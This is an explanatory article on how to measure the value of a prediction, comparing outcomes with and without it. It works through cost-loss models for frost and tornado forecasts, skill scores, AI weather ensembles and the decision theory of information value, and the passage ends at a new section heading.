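# The value of a prediction: comparing outcomes with and without it as model quality rises

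## What it means for a prediction to be worth something

The value of a prediction is the difference between what a person or system achieves with it and without it. It is measured in the units of the outcome, such as money, days of waiting or lives. Economists and decision theorists study this as the "value of information". Meteorologists, doctors and operations researchers have developed their own versions to suit the decisions in their fields, such as whether to cover a crop tonight or which patients to send for a biopsy.

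A prediction's value is separate from its accuracy. In *What is a good forecast?*, the meteorologist Allan Murphy (1993) distinguished a forecast's quality, meaning how well it matches what happens, from its value, meaning the benefit decision makers get by using it. A forecast acquires value by influencing what people do. Murphy wrote that "forecasts possess no intrinsic value", a line that Palmer and Richardson (2014) quote at the start of *Decisions, decisions…!*.

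A prediction is worth something only if it changes an action and that action changes the outcome. The forecast verification guide of CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season. The forecast is almost always right, but nobody acts differently because of it, so it has no value. A correct frost warning is also worthless to a grower whose heaters have no fuel.

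### Running the same system twice

To put a number on value, run the same system twice, once with the prediction and once without, and hold everything else fixed.

1. Name the outcome and its unit.
2. Fix the baseline, which is the outcome the system achieves without the prediction. This can mean the best rule available without it or the rule people actually follow, and the two can give very different answers. What the decision maker does when there is no prediction is the default action.
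3. For each prediction that the model can issue, find the action with the best expected outcome.
4. Average the outcomes over all cases, counting each kind of case as often as it occurs, and take the difference from the baseline.
5. Do steps 3 and 4 again with a predictor that is never wrong. The result is the value of perfect prediction, the most that any predictor of that quantity can add.

The relative value is the result of step 4 divided by the result of step 5. It is 1 for a perfect predictor and 0 for one that adds nothing. Palmer and Richardson use this scale for weather forecasts. If perfect forecasts would save the European economy €100 billion, a system with a relative value of 0.2 would save €20 billion. A value curve plots value against the quality of the predictor.

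In symbols, let $S(d,\omega)$ be the payoff from decision $d$ when the true state of the world is $\omega$, and let $v$ be the prediction. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) writes the two runs, with and without the prediction, as

$$R(V) = \mathbf{E}_{v}\big[\max_{d} \mathbf{E}[S(d,\omega)\mid v]\big], \qquad R(\emptyset) = \max_{d} \mathbf{E}[S(d,\omega)].$$

The value is $R(V) - R(\emptyset)$. The two terms differ in where the maximum is taken. Without a prediction, the decision maker picks one action for all cases and gets its average result. With a prediction, they pick after seeing $v$, so the action can vary from case to case. The difference can't be negative, because the decision maker can always ignore the prediction, as *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues, and pick the same action every time. The formula assumes the best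 possible use of the prediction, so people who misread or overweight it will get less.

### Frost on one night in five

Suppose frost strikes on 20% of nights. Protecting the crop costs 1 per night, and frost on an unprotected crop costs 10. With no forecast, a grower who never protects loses 0.2 × 10 = 2.00 a night on average, and one who always protects pays 1.00. Always protecting is the best rule, so the baseline expense is 1.00 a night.

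A perfect forecast lets the grower protect only on frost nights, so the average cost is 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 a night. Perfect prediction is therefore worth 0.80 a night. No forecast can save the remaining 0.20, because the grower still has to pay for protection when frost comes.

Now let the forecast be right with probability $q$, on frost nights and on clear nights alike. Take $q$ = 0.8 and a thousand nights. Of the 200 frost nights, the grower gets a warning on 160 and protects (expense 160), and gets none on 40 and loses the crop (expense 400). Of the 800 clear nights, 160 bring a false warning and needless protection (expense 160). The total is 720, or 0.72 a night, so the forecast is worth 0.28. For any $q$, the expense of following the forecast is

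$$0.2\,[\,q + 10(1-q)\,] + 0.8\,(1-q) = 2.8 - 2.6q.$$

This expense is below 1.00 only when $q$ exceeds 1.8/2.6, or about 0.69.

| Chance that the forecast is right ($q$) | Chance of frost after a "clear" forecast | Expense if the grower follows the forecast | Expense under the best use | Value | Relative value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 14.3% | 1.24 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 9.7% | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
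| 0.8 | 5.9% | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 2.7% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1 |

The second column shows why the first row is zero. Protection costs a tenth of the loss, so it pays whenever the chance of frost exceeds 10%. A forecast with $q$ = 0.6 carries some information, since a "clear" forecast lowers the chance of frost from 20% to 14.3%. But 14.3% is still above 10%, so the grower should protect every night, just as they would without the forecast.

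The value curve for this grower is flat at zero from $q$ = 0.5, a coin toss, to 0.69, then rises linearly by 0.26 for every 0.1 increase in $q$. The general theory of information value explains why such flat starts are common. Improving the forecast from 0.55 to 0.68 would be real scientific work but would save the grower nothing, while the same improvement from 0.80 to 0.93 would save 0.34 a night. The same forecast would have a different value curve for a grower with different costs.

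Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, proved the general version of the result in the first row. They show that a signal's value equals the average loss from sticking with the default action after seeing it. For the grower with $q$ = 0.8, "clear" forecasts come on 68% of nights. Protecting the crop on those nights costs 1, while leaving it open would cost 0.59 on average, so sticking with protection loses 0.41. Multiplying 0.41 by 0.68 gives the 0.28 in the table. If no signal ever changes the decision maker's belief enough to make another action better, the value is exactly zero, however much the signal improves predictive accuracy.

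They also show that a signal can improve predictions a lot without improving decisions. In one of their simulations, a signal improved log-loss (a standard penalty for misplaced confidence in probabilities) by 0.595, more than in any other simulation, but had no value in any case because one safe action remained best under every belief the signal could produce. In another, the signal improved log-loss by only 0.408 but had value in 38% of cases. They then used real chest X-rays to measure what each of five radiologists' readings added to a classifier for each of five medical conditions, giving 25 pairings. The readings improved prediction substantially on average. When errors were weighted so that it was right to act only above a probability of 5/6, the estimated value was zero throughout for 18 of the 25 pairings. When the threshold was 1/2, the same readings had some value in all 25.

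### Accuracy and the other measures of quality

The most famous demonstration that accuracy misleads is from 1884. J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps had issued 2,803 experimental forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado" for districts of the central and eastern United States, and 96.6% of them were correct. Two months later the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecast of "no tornado" every time would have been correct in 98.2% of cases and needed no study of the weather at all. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, reconstructed the counts:

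| | Tornado occurred | No tornado occurred | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's forecasts had value for someone with the grower's costs of 1 for protection and 10 for an unprotected strike. Without a forecast, the best rule when tornadoes are this rare is never to protect, which costs 51 × 10 = 510 over the whole period. Following Finley costs 330, made up of 100 for the protected cases and 230 for the 23 misses. His forecasts therefore save 180, while a forecaster who never issues a warning saves nothing despite being more accurate.

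*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) gives two general reasons why the share of correct decisions is a poor measure of decision quality. First, a sound decision can turn out badly when outcomes depend partly on chance. Second, the measure treats all errors as equally costly, but a missed frost costs the grower ten times as much as a false alarm.

Finer measures of quality keep the two kinds of error apart. The base rate is how often the event occurs: 20% for the frost, 1.8% for Finley's tornadoes. The hit rate is the share of events for which the predictor gives a warning, and the false alarm rate is the share of non-events for which it does so. Finley's hit rate was 28/51, or 55%, and his false alarm rate 72/2,752, or 2.6%. (The false alarm *ratio* is something else, the share of warnings that turn out to be wrong, which for Finley was 72%.)

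The grower needs these numbers because frost forecasts that are each correct on 90% of nights can differ in value. The forecast in the table, with a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%, is worth 0.54 a night. A second catches every frost but gives a false alarm on 12.5% of clear nights. Following it costs 0.30 a night, and it is worth 0.70. A third never gives a false alarm but misses half the frosts. Following it costs 1.10 a night, more than protecting every night, so it is worth nothing.

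Which real forecasting system is more useful also depends on the decision. *Assessing The Real-World Economic Value of Weather Forecasts under Compounding Extremes* (Olivetti, Messori and colleagues, 2026) compared a physics-based and an AI forecasting system from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. In some southern European cities, the physics-based system, which catches more of the events, was more useful where protection was cheap relative to the loss. The AI system, which gives fewer false alarms, was more useful where protection cost more. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) tested a numerical and a machine learning model on simulated decisions about frost protection, heat protection and wind power, and found that the ranking of the models could change even between tasks that seemed similar.

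Many models give a probability or a score, and the user chooses the cut-off above which to act. Each cut-off has its own hit rate and false alarm rate, and the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the first against the second for every cut-off. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen event got a higher score than a randomly chosen non-event, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. For the yes/no forecasts in the frost table, the area equals $q$, so a forecast with an area of 0.69 is worth nothing to this grower. For predictions of a quantity, such as how many days a patient will stay in hospital, the usual measure is explained variance (R²), the share of the variation in the outcome that the predictor accounts for, from 0 to 1. These measures don't include the costs or the available actions, so finding the value of a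 prediction still requires steps 1 to 3 of the procedure.

In a 1966 paper that Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, the engineer Ronald Howard complained that Shannon's measure assigns the same information to losing all one's assets in the stock market as to having whale steak for supper, if the two are equally probable. He instead asked what a company should pay a clairvoyant. In his example, a firm bidding for a contract is unsure of its own cost (anywhere from 0 to 1, all values equally likely) and of the lowest rival bid (anywhere from 0 to 2). Its best bid is 5/4, for an expected profit of 9/32, or 0.281. Perfect knowledge of the rival's bid doubles that profit, while perfect knowledge of its own cost adds only 1/96, or about 0.01. The cost prediction is nearly worthless despite never being wrong, because the firm's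 best bid changes only modestly with its cost and the gain from adjusting it is small.

### What a weak baseline does

Suppose an analyst measures the frost forecast against a grower who never protects. The baseline expense is then 2.00 a night instead of 1.00, and every forecast looks better by up to 1.00. Perfect prediction appears to be worth 1.80, and the forecast with $q$ = 0.6, whose value was zero, appears to be worth 0.76. Even a coin toss, which costs 1.50 a night to follow, appears to save 0.50, because a grower who follows it protects half the time.

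If the grower really does never protect, adopting the forecast with $q$ = 0.8 would cut the nightly expense from 2.00 to 0.72, a saving of 1.28. But the grower could save 1.00 of that without a forecast, by protecting every night, so only the other 0.28 requires the forecast. Comparing the forecast with the rule in use shows what adopting it will change, while comparing it with the best rule that doesn't use it shows what the predictive information itself contributes. The second comparison gives the number to use when deciding how much to spend on a better model.

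A definition of a prediction's value can include a choice of baseline that is easy to miss. Xu (2026), in *One if by Land, Two if by Sea*, defines the value of prediction as the improvement over a decision maker who observes part of the world but infers nothing from it about the rest. In Xu's example, a driver sees a truck brake in the next lane and considers moving into the gap. The truck may be braking for a hidden car that is cutting in. A hidden car cuts in 15% of the time overall, but 60% of the time when the truck brakes. A driver who uses the 15% figure changes lanes and suffers an average loss of 0.02 across all situations. A driver who predicts the hidden car from the braking stays in lane and loses nothing, so prediction is worth 0.02 by this definition. But a driver who never looked at the truck would also have stayed in lane and lost nothing, so seeing the truck and predicting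 the car are together worth zero compared with the best rule that uses no observations.

Public valuations also have to choose a baseline. UK Climate Resilience's *Guidance for valuation of climate services* (2021) has analysts compare a new or enhanced service with a baseline without it, and London Economics' *The economic value of the Met Office* (2024) shows how much the result depends on the baseline. Compared with having no Met Office at all, Britain's national weather service brings the country estimated benefits of £52.6 billion over 2024 to 2033. A hypothetical "basic" service, with core forecasts of lower quality and the aviation services that regulations require, would bring £22.4 billion, so the existing Met Office adds £30.2 billion to that. The benefit is smaller against this second baseline, but the return on public spending is higher. Public spending would be £2.8 billion for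 the existing service and £2.3 billion for the basic one, so the extra £0.5 billion brings benefits of about sixty times its cost, compared with about nineteen times for the service as a whole.

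## Weather forecasts and the cost of protection, 1922 to 2026

In November 1884, as part of the dispute over Finley's tornado forecasts, the philosopher Charles Peirce published a short paper in *Science* with a new measure of forecasting success and a formula for the average profit per forecast. Murphy thinks the formula was quite possibly the first analytical treatment of what weather forecasts are worth.

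In the model that meteorologists use today, the user either pays for protection or risks a loss. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces it to a 1922 paper by the Swedish meteorologist Anders Ångström. In 1952 the American meteorologist J. C. Thompson argued that yes/no forecasts serve many users badly. Murphy worked out the consequences for probability forecasts in papers of 1966 and 1977, and in 1987 he and Martin Ehrendorfer showed that a forecast can become more accurate yet less valuable. In 2000 Richardson applied the model to the forecasts of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), and his measure of relative value is still standard.

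### The cost-loss model

Protection costs $C$ each time, whether or not the event occurs. An unprotected user loses $L$ if the event occurs, and protection averts the whole loss. The cost-loss ratio is $\alpha = C/L$. It lies between 0 and 1 for anyone with a real decision to make, since protection that costs more than the loss is never worth buying. The base rate is $s$, the hit rate is $H$ and the false alarm rate is $F$.

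A user without a forecast can protect every time, for $C$, or never, for an average of $sL$. The baseline is the cheaper of the two, which Richardson calls the climatological expense because the user needs to know only how often the event occurs. With perfect forecasts the user protects only when the event is coming. With an actual forecast the user pays for protection after every warning, right or wrong, and suffers the loss after every miss. The three average expenses are

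$$E_{\text{clim}}=\min(C,\,sL),\qquad E_{\text{perfect}}=sC,\qquad E_{\text{forecast}}=sHC+(1-s)FC+s(1-H)L.$$

Dividing every term by $L$ leaves relative value depending on only four numbers, of which two describe the forecast, one the event and one the user:

$$V=\frac{E_{\text{clim}}-E_{\text{forecast}}}{E_{\text{clim}}-E_{\text{perfect}}}=\frac{\min(\alpha,s)-F(1-s)\alpha+Hs(1-\alpha)-s}{\min(\alpha,s)-s\alpha}.$$

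The formula is easier to read with the abbreviation $\varphi=\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{1-s}{s}$, which is below 1 when the cost-loss ratio is below the base rate and above 1 when it is higher. Then

$$V=(1-F)-\frac{1-H}{\varphi}\ \ \text{if }\alpha\le s,\qquad\qquad V=H-\varphi F\ \ \text{if }\alpha\ge s.$$

Without a forecast, users with cheap protection ($\alpha$ below $s$) always protect. A forecast saves them the expense on event-free days when it correctly predicts no event, but its misses leave them unprotected. Users with expensive protection never protect without a forecast, so they gain from its hits and lose from its false alarms.

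As $\alpha$ rises, the first expression grows until $\alpha=s$, and the second shrinks from there. Both equal $H-F$ at $\alpha=s$. The peak relative value of any yes/no forecast is therefore its hit rate minus its false alarm rate. The user whose cost-loss ratio equals the base rate gets this peak value, because always protecting and never protecting cost that user the same.

$H-F$ is also the measure Peirce proposed in 1884. He derived it differently, by imagining that an infallible forecaster issued some fraction of the forecasts and a random one issued the rest, then solving for the fraction that would produce the observed counts. For Finley's forecasts, that fraction is 0.523. Meteorologists have since rediscovered the measure more than once, so it is also called the Kuipers score and the true skill statistic.

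### Value by user

Setting $V$ to zero in the two expressions shows that a yes/no forecast has value only for users whose cost-loss ratio lies between the chance of the event after no warning and the chance after a warning. Whatever the forecast, users below that range should protect themselves and users above it should not.

A tornado followed 28% of Finley's "tornado" forecasts and 0.85% of his "no tornado" forecasts. A user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.018, equal to the base rate of tornadoes, would have gained 52% of the value of perfect prediction. A user with a ratio of 0.1 would have gained 39%. At a ratio of 0.3, the false alarms cost more than the hits save, so the user would do better to ignore the forecasts.

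Richardson found the same pattern in modern forecasts. He studied ECMWF's single "control" forecast, made five days ahead, of whether more than 1 mm of rain would fall in 24 hours. His data covered the northern hemisphere outside the tropics in the winter of 2001–02. Users with a cost-loss ratio near 0.3 could get up to about 40% of the value of perfect prediction, while those with ratios above 0.6 or below 0.2 got nothing. These two limits imply that it rained after about a fifth of the dry forecasts and did not rain after about two fifths of the wet ones.

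Relative value can also make a forecast look more useful than it is, because even perfect prediction may save little. From the expenses above, perfect prediction saves $(1-s)C$ for users who protect by default and $s(L-C)$ for users who don't. The second saving approaches zero as the cost of protection approaches the loss.

Suppose a grower faces frost on 20% of nights and pays 1 per night of protection, as in the first example, but has a hardier crop that loses only 1.2 in an unprotected frost. Without a forecast, the best rule is never to protect, which costs 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24 a night. Perfect forecasts lower the cost to 0.20, so no frost forecast can save this grower more than 0.04 a night.

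If the forecast is right 95% of the time, on frost nights and clear nights alike, then over a thousand nights the grower protects on 190 frost nights at a cost of 190, loses the crop on 10 at a cost of 12, and protects needlessly on 40 clear nights at a cost of 40. Following the forecast therefore costs 242 in total, or 0.242 a night, slightly more than the 0.240 a night that never protecting would cost.

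For accuracy $q$, the expected expense of following the forecast is $1.04-0.84q$ a night, which is below the 0.24 expense of never protecting only when $q$ exceeds 95.2%. This grower should protect only when the chance of frost is above 1/1.2, or 83.3%, and at 95% accuracy frost follows 190 of the 230 warnings, or 82.6%. Accuracy of 99% would save about 0.03 a night, and a perfect forecast would save only 0.04.

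### Why probabilities serve more users than yes/no forecasts

A forecaster who issues a yes/no forecast has to decide how likely an event must be before warning of it, and that threshold suits some users and not others. A probability forecast lets each user set their own threshold.

If the chance of the event is $p$, protecting costs $C$ and not protecting costs $pL$ on average, so the user should protect when $p$ is greater than the cost-loss ratio, $C/L$. Carter (1972), in *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies*, credits this rule to a 1955 paper by Thompson and Glenn Brier. The rule works only if the probabilities are reliable, meaning that rain comes on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Forecasters can usually fix unreliable probabilities by relabelling them. For example, if rain follows 40% of the "30%" forecasts, they can issue those forecasts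 as 40% instead.

A hypothetical example shows how much the extra detail in a probability forecast is worth. Over 1,000 days, 300 of them rainy, a forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on 450 days, 35% on 300 days, 50% on 150 days and 75% on 100 days, and rain occurs at the stated rate in each group. A colleague converts these into yes/no forecasts by predicting rain whenever the chance is at least 50%. Rain then follows 60% of the "rain" forecasts and 20% of the others, much like Richardson's control forecast.

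| User's cost-loss ratio | Relative value of the yes/no forecast | Relative value of the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.06 |

The probabilities are never worse than the yes/no forecast, because any user can turn them back into it. Users with ratios between 0.35 and 0.5 gain nothing from them, because they would have chosen the same cut-off as the colleague. All other users gain. For example, a user with a ratio of 0.2 can stop protecting on the 450 days with a 10% chance, which the yes/no forecast groups with the days at 35%.

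Weather services get their probabilities mainly from ensembles. They run the model many times from slightly different starting conditions and count the share of runs in which the event occurs. For rain in winter 2001–02, Richardson found that ECMWF's ensemble gave every user more value than the control forecast did, and gave some value to a much wider range of users. ECMWF also found that the ensemble had greater value at all cost-loss ratios than its high-resolution run, which is a better single forecast than the control.

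*The Potential Economic Benefits of Improvements in Weather Forecasting* (Thompson, 1972), a NASA-funded study, estimated the national savings possible from better forecast information. Thompson combined the verification records of American forecasts with a survey of weather losses in farming, industry and other activities. The survey put losses at $12.7 billion a year, of which users could have averted $5.3 billion with adequate warning. He estimated that giving users information about the uncertainty of existing forecasts, so that each could act at their own threshold, would save $322 million a year. Improving the forecasts enough for users to make errorless decisions would save another $417 million a year.

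So more than two fifths of the possible gain could be achieved without any advance in meteorology. Together the two sums came to only 14% of the losses that warnings could avert, partly because users would still have to pay for protection and partly because the forecasts were already fairly useful. The possible gain varied with the range of the forecast, from about 3% of avertable losses for three-hour forecasts of cloud ceiling and visibility to nearly 30% for seasonal forecasts, which had the most room for improvement. Many of the survey's answers were estimates rather than figures from accounts, so the dollar figures are rough.

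### When a skill score measures value

Forecasters mostly judge probability forecasts by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). The Brier skill score rescales it so that always forecasting the base rate scores 0 and perfect forecasts score 1. Murphy showed in 1966 that this score has an exact monetary meaning for one particular population of users.

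Suppose that every user has the same loss, $L=1$, and that their cost-loss ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1. On a day with forecast probability $p$, users with ratios below $p$ protect and pay $\alpha$ each. The rest pay $y$, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The average expense over all users is

$$\int_0^p \alpha\,d\alpha+(1-p)\,y=\tfrac12p^2+(1-p)\,y.$$

With a perfect forecast ($p=y$), this population's expense would be $\tfrac12y$. Because $y^2=y$, the difference is $\tfrac12(p-y)^2$, half the squared error. The Brier score is therefore twice the average amount by which the population's expenses exceed those under perfect prediction. The Brier skill score is the share of the possible saving that the population obtains. For the invented rain forecaster, the score is 0.21.

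The result depends on users' cost-loss ratios being spread evenly between 0 and 1, and those of real users don't seem to be. The ratios Richardson collected from earlier studies were 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel on aircraft and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. None is above 0.125, yet the Brier skill score gives seven eighths of its weight to users with ratios above that level.

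This matters a great deal for rare events. ECMWF's five-day ensemble forecasts of more than 20 mm of rain in a day, an event with a base rate of 2%, had a Brier skill score of 0.06, which looks nearly useless. Yet their relative value peaked at about 0.6, for users with low ratios. Another common measure, the ROC skill score, rescales the area under the ROC curve so that guessing scores 0. For a yes/no forecast it equals $H-F$, the peak relative value. For probability forecasts it is always somewhat higher than the peak, and here it was 0.65. Richardson suggests treating the Brier and ROC skill scores as rough lower and upper bounds on value. That is sensible when nobody knows who the users are, but a range of 0.06 to 0.65 is too wide to determine whether a forecast is worth paying for.

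Murphy and Ehrendorfer showed in 1987 that a more accurate forecast can be less valuable to some users, again because a single score can't reflect every user's needs. Suppose two reliable forecasts predict an event with a base rate of 20%. Forecast A gives a 2% chance on half of all nights and 38% on the other half. Forecast B gives 12% on nine nights in ten and 92% on the tenth. B has the better Brier score, 0.102 against 0.128 (lower is better). But B is worthless to a user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1, because its probabilities are all above 10% and the user protects every night anyway. A lets that user skip protection on half the nights and provides half the value of perfect prediction. For a user with a ratio of 0.5, A is worthless and B provides 42% of the value of perfect prediction.

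The choice of score also affects where a weather service spends its money. In an idealised study, Richardson asked how many runs an ensemble needs. Measured by the Brier skill score, increasing the number beyond 30 to 50 brought little improvement. When he gave more weight to users with low cost-loss ratios and considered an event with a base rate of 1%, adding runs could bring benefits up to several hundred. Users with very low ratios need to distinguish a 0.5% chance from a 1% chance, which an ensemble of 50 can't do. Increasing the resolution of ECMWF's ensemble benefited all the users he examined, but those with low ratios gained the most.

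### AI weather models in 2026

AI weather models learn from past weather how the atmosphere develops, instead of solving the equations of physics. Most of the early ones issued a single forecast. GenCast, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, produced an ensemble of forecasts, which had greater economic value than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Developers have since regularly included relative value in their tests of these models.

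The clearest figures by lead time come from *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), which tests two versions of Aardvark Weather. The original version turns raw observations directly into a single forecast. For the second, Almeida, Otero and colleagues added randomness at two points in the model, retrained it and ran it 49 times for each forecast. They compared the two versions on the weather of 2018, counting a value as an event if it was in the top or bottom tenth for the place. The table gives peak relative values, so its figures apply to the users who gain most from the forecasts, those with a cost-loss ratio of about 0.1.

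| Forecast | Days ahead | Single forecast | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weather variables, global grid | 10 | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| Temperature at weather stations | 1 | 0.47 | 0.68 to 0.71 |
| Temperature at weather stations | 10 | 0.04 to 0.05 | 0.26 to 0.27 |
| Unusually warm days, West African stations | 1 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| Unusually warm days, West African stations | 5 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Strong wind at weather stations | 1 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
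| Strong wind at weather stations | 7 | 0 | 0 |

The ensemble was also useful to more users. One day ahead, the single forecast on the global grid had value for ratios between about 0.06 and 0.56, while the ensemble had value for ratios between 0.01 and 0.89.

Better accuracy explains only a small part of the ensemble's higher value. At ten days, the average of the 49 runs had a typical error 13.6% smaller than the single forecast's, while the ensemble's peak value was more than four times as high. In West Africa, the single forecast and the ensemble were about equally accurate for temperature at most lead times, yet the ensemble was worth several times as much. At the Pacific stations, the ensemble average was up to 13% less accurate than the single forecast two to four days ahead, but the ensemble still had more value. Most of the gain seems to come from giving users probabilities that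 they can compare with their own thresholds, as Thompson recommended in 1952. ECMWF's operational ensemble still makes better probability forecasts than this model at every lead time.

For heavy rain, the relevant lead times are hours. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *MW-Nowcast*, tested a Microsoft model that predicts rain from radar images up to six hours ahead. They measured relative value at two, four and six hours for rain heavier than 16 and 32 mm an hour. At four and six hours in the United States, MW-Nowcast had positive value over a broad range of cost-loss ratios, while the three rival methods had values close to zero. Two features of the test limit how widely the result applies. The ensemble had only four members, so its lowest nonzero probability was 25%, which is coarse for users with low cost-loss ratios. The test cases were also chosen to include many severe storms. Relative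 value depends on the base rate, so a city that must decide every day, mostly in quiet weather, would get different figures.

The ranking of the leading models also varies with the user and the lead time. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (Rauba, Cikojević and colleagues, 2026) compared GEM-2, a model from the forecasting company Salient, with ECMWF's ensemble and with FGN, Google DeepMind's successor to GenCast. GEM-2 directly predicts quantities that users act on, such as the day's highest temperature, so they don't have to estimate them from snapshots a few hours apart. It had the highest value for short-range temperature and, at most lead times, for daily maximum temperature. FGN was better at 7 and 14 days, especially for wind, rain and the pressure pattern aloft. GEM-2 also beat ECMWF's ensemble for most variables.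 But for rain, wind and the pressure pattern, all three provided little value to users with cost-loss ratios below 0.01, who stand to lose more than a hundred times what protection costs. Those users go without protection only when the forecast gives the event almost no chance of happening, and no current model can reliably identify such cases.

### Users who fear a large total loss

All the figures so far are for users who want the lowest average expense over many decisions. A small farm may go out of business before its gains and losses average out. In 1972, Carter and Thompson examined a cautious strategy in which a user with limited capital protects even at probabilities somewhat below the cost-loss ratio, to avoid a ruinous run of losses. Carter estimated that for aircraft operations at Seattle, using five-hour forecasts of cloud ceiling, the average expense was 10.3% of avertable losses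 under the best long-run strategy and 11.2% under the cautious one. With perfect forecasts it would have been 7.8%.

Stephenson (2025) analyses the problem mathematically in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, using the example of a 30-day month with a one-in-thirty chance of a damaging freeze each day. A freeze causes a loss of 1, and protection costs 0.1. Warning more readily raises both the hit rate and the false alarm rate. These rates follow a ROC curve on which the odds of a warning are ten times as high before a freeze as before a mild day.

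The average total loss is lowest at a false alarm rate of 0.08. Stephenson then looked for the rule that minimises a large loss instead, using Value-at-Risk, a total that the user's losses will exceed only with some small chosen probability. That rule has a false alarm rate of 0.23. His formulas give the following figures for the month:

| Rule | Warnings per month | Average total loss | Standard deviation of total loss |
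|---|---|---|---|
| Never protect | 0 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Lowest average loss ($F$ = 0.08) | 2.8 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Lowest Value-at-Risk ($F$ = 0.23) | 7.4 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Always protect | 30 | 3.00 | 0 |
| Perfect forecasts | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

False alarms add a small, predictable expense, while misses make the total vary widely. A user who fears a bad month accepts nearly five more warnings, almost all of them false, to reduce the spread from 0.74 to 0.54. The forecast is worth almost nothing to this user by the usual measure, relative value as Richardson defined it, because the average loss of 0.99 is barely below the 1.00 of never protecting. That measure leaves out the protection the user gains against bad months.

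The difference grows as events become rarer. Acting on warnings beats never protecting, on average, only if the number of warnings per event stays below the hit rate divided by the cost-loss ratio. As events become more extreme, hit rates tend towards zero, so the forecaster must eventually issue far fewer warnings than there are events. A user who cares about large totals can benefit from warnings issued at a rate closer to that of the events. Stephenson's calculation assumes that days are independent, but days in real cold spells and heat waves are not. Runs of bad days generally make the total more variable, which strengthens the case for the more cautious rule.

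## The general theory of information value and the shape of its curve, 1951 to 2024

The cost-loss model covers a choice between two actions, but between 1951 and 1966 statisticians and decision theorists built a theory that covers any decision and any kind of prediction. The statistician David Blackwell asked when one source of information is better than another for every user. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) explained how to calculate, before collecting a sample, how much it should improve a decision. Ronald Howard's clairvoyant of 1966 is the special case of a source that is never wrong. In 1984 the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz studied the shape of the value curve and found that a little information can be worth nothing.

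### The value of an imperfect prediction

A prediction helps a single user only by changing what the user believes. Let $p$ list the probabilities the user gives to the possible states of the world, $u(a,\omega)$ the payoff from action $a$ in state $\omega$, and $v(p)$ the expected payoff from the best action for someone with those beliefs. The user starts with beliefs $p_0$, and a prediction $y$ changes them to $p_y$. The value of an imperfect prediction is the expected best payoff after it minus the best payoff before it:

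$$v(p)=\max_a \sum_\omega p(\omega)\,u(a,\omega),\qquad\qquad \text{value}=\mathbf{E}_y\big[v(p_y)\big]-v(p_0).$$

This gives the same number as running the system twice, with the advantage of separating the decision, which determines $v$, from the predictor, which determines how far beliefs move.

For the grower who pays 1 for protection and loses 10 in an unprotected frost, $v$ is minus the smaller of 1 and $10p$, where $p$ is the chance of frost. It falls in a straight line from 0 to −1 as $p$ rises from 0 to 10%, then stays at −1 because the grower protects at any higher chance. A forecast that is right 80% of the time lowers the grower's estimate of $p$ to 5.9% on 68% of nights, which raises $v$ from −1 to −0.59. On the other nights $v$ stays at −1, so the average gain is the 0.28 found earlier.

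To prove that a prediction's value can't be negative, let $a_0$ be the best action without the prediction. After any prediction $y$, the best action does at least as well as $a_0$, so $v(p_y)\ge\sum_\omega p_y(\omega)u(a_0,\omega)$. Correct beliefs average out to the starting beliefs $p_0$. When we average both sides over all predictions, the right-hand side therefore becomes the payoff of $a_0$ under $p_0$, which is $v(p_0)$.

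The proof assumes the user can ignore the prediction and knows how reliable it is. A grower whose contract requires following a forecast that is right 60% of the time spends 1.24 a night instead of 1.00. So does a grower who is free to choose but wrongly thinks the same forecast is right 80% of the time.

It also requires that other people not react to the information. Stiglitz (2000), in *The Contributions of the Economics of Information to Twentieth Century Economics*, recalls two ways this fails. Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1971 that learning something before others do may only transfer money from them, without improving how anyone uses resources. Kenneth Arrow added that information can destroy opportunities to share risk. Suppose frost will hit exactly one of two farms, each equally likely, and cost its owner 10. If the owners agree beforehand to split the damage, each loses 5 for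 certain. If a perfect forecast comes out before they sign, the owner of the safe farm will refuse, so before the forecast each owner faces an even chance of losing 10. The average loss is the same, but if the owners dislike risk and can do nothing to protect the crop, both would have preferred the agreement, and the forecast harms them both.

### When one predictor is better for everyone

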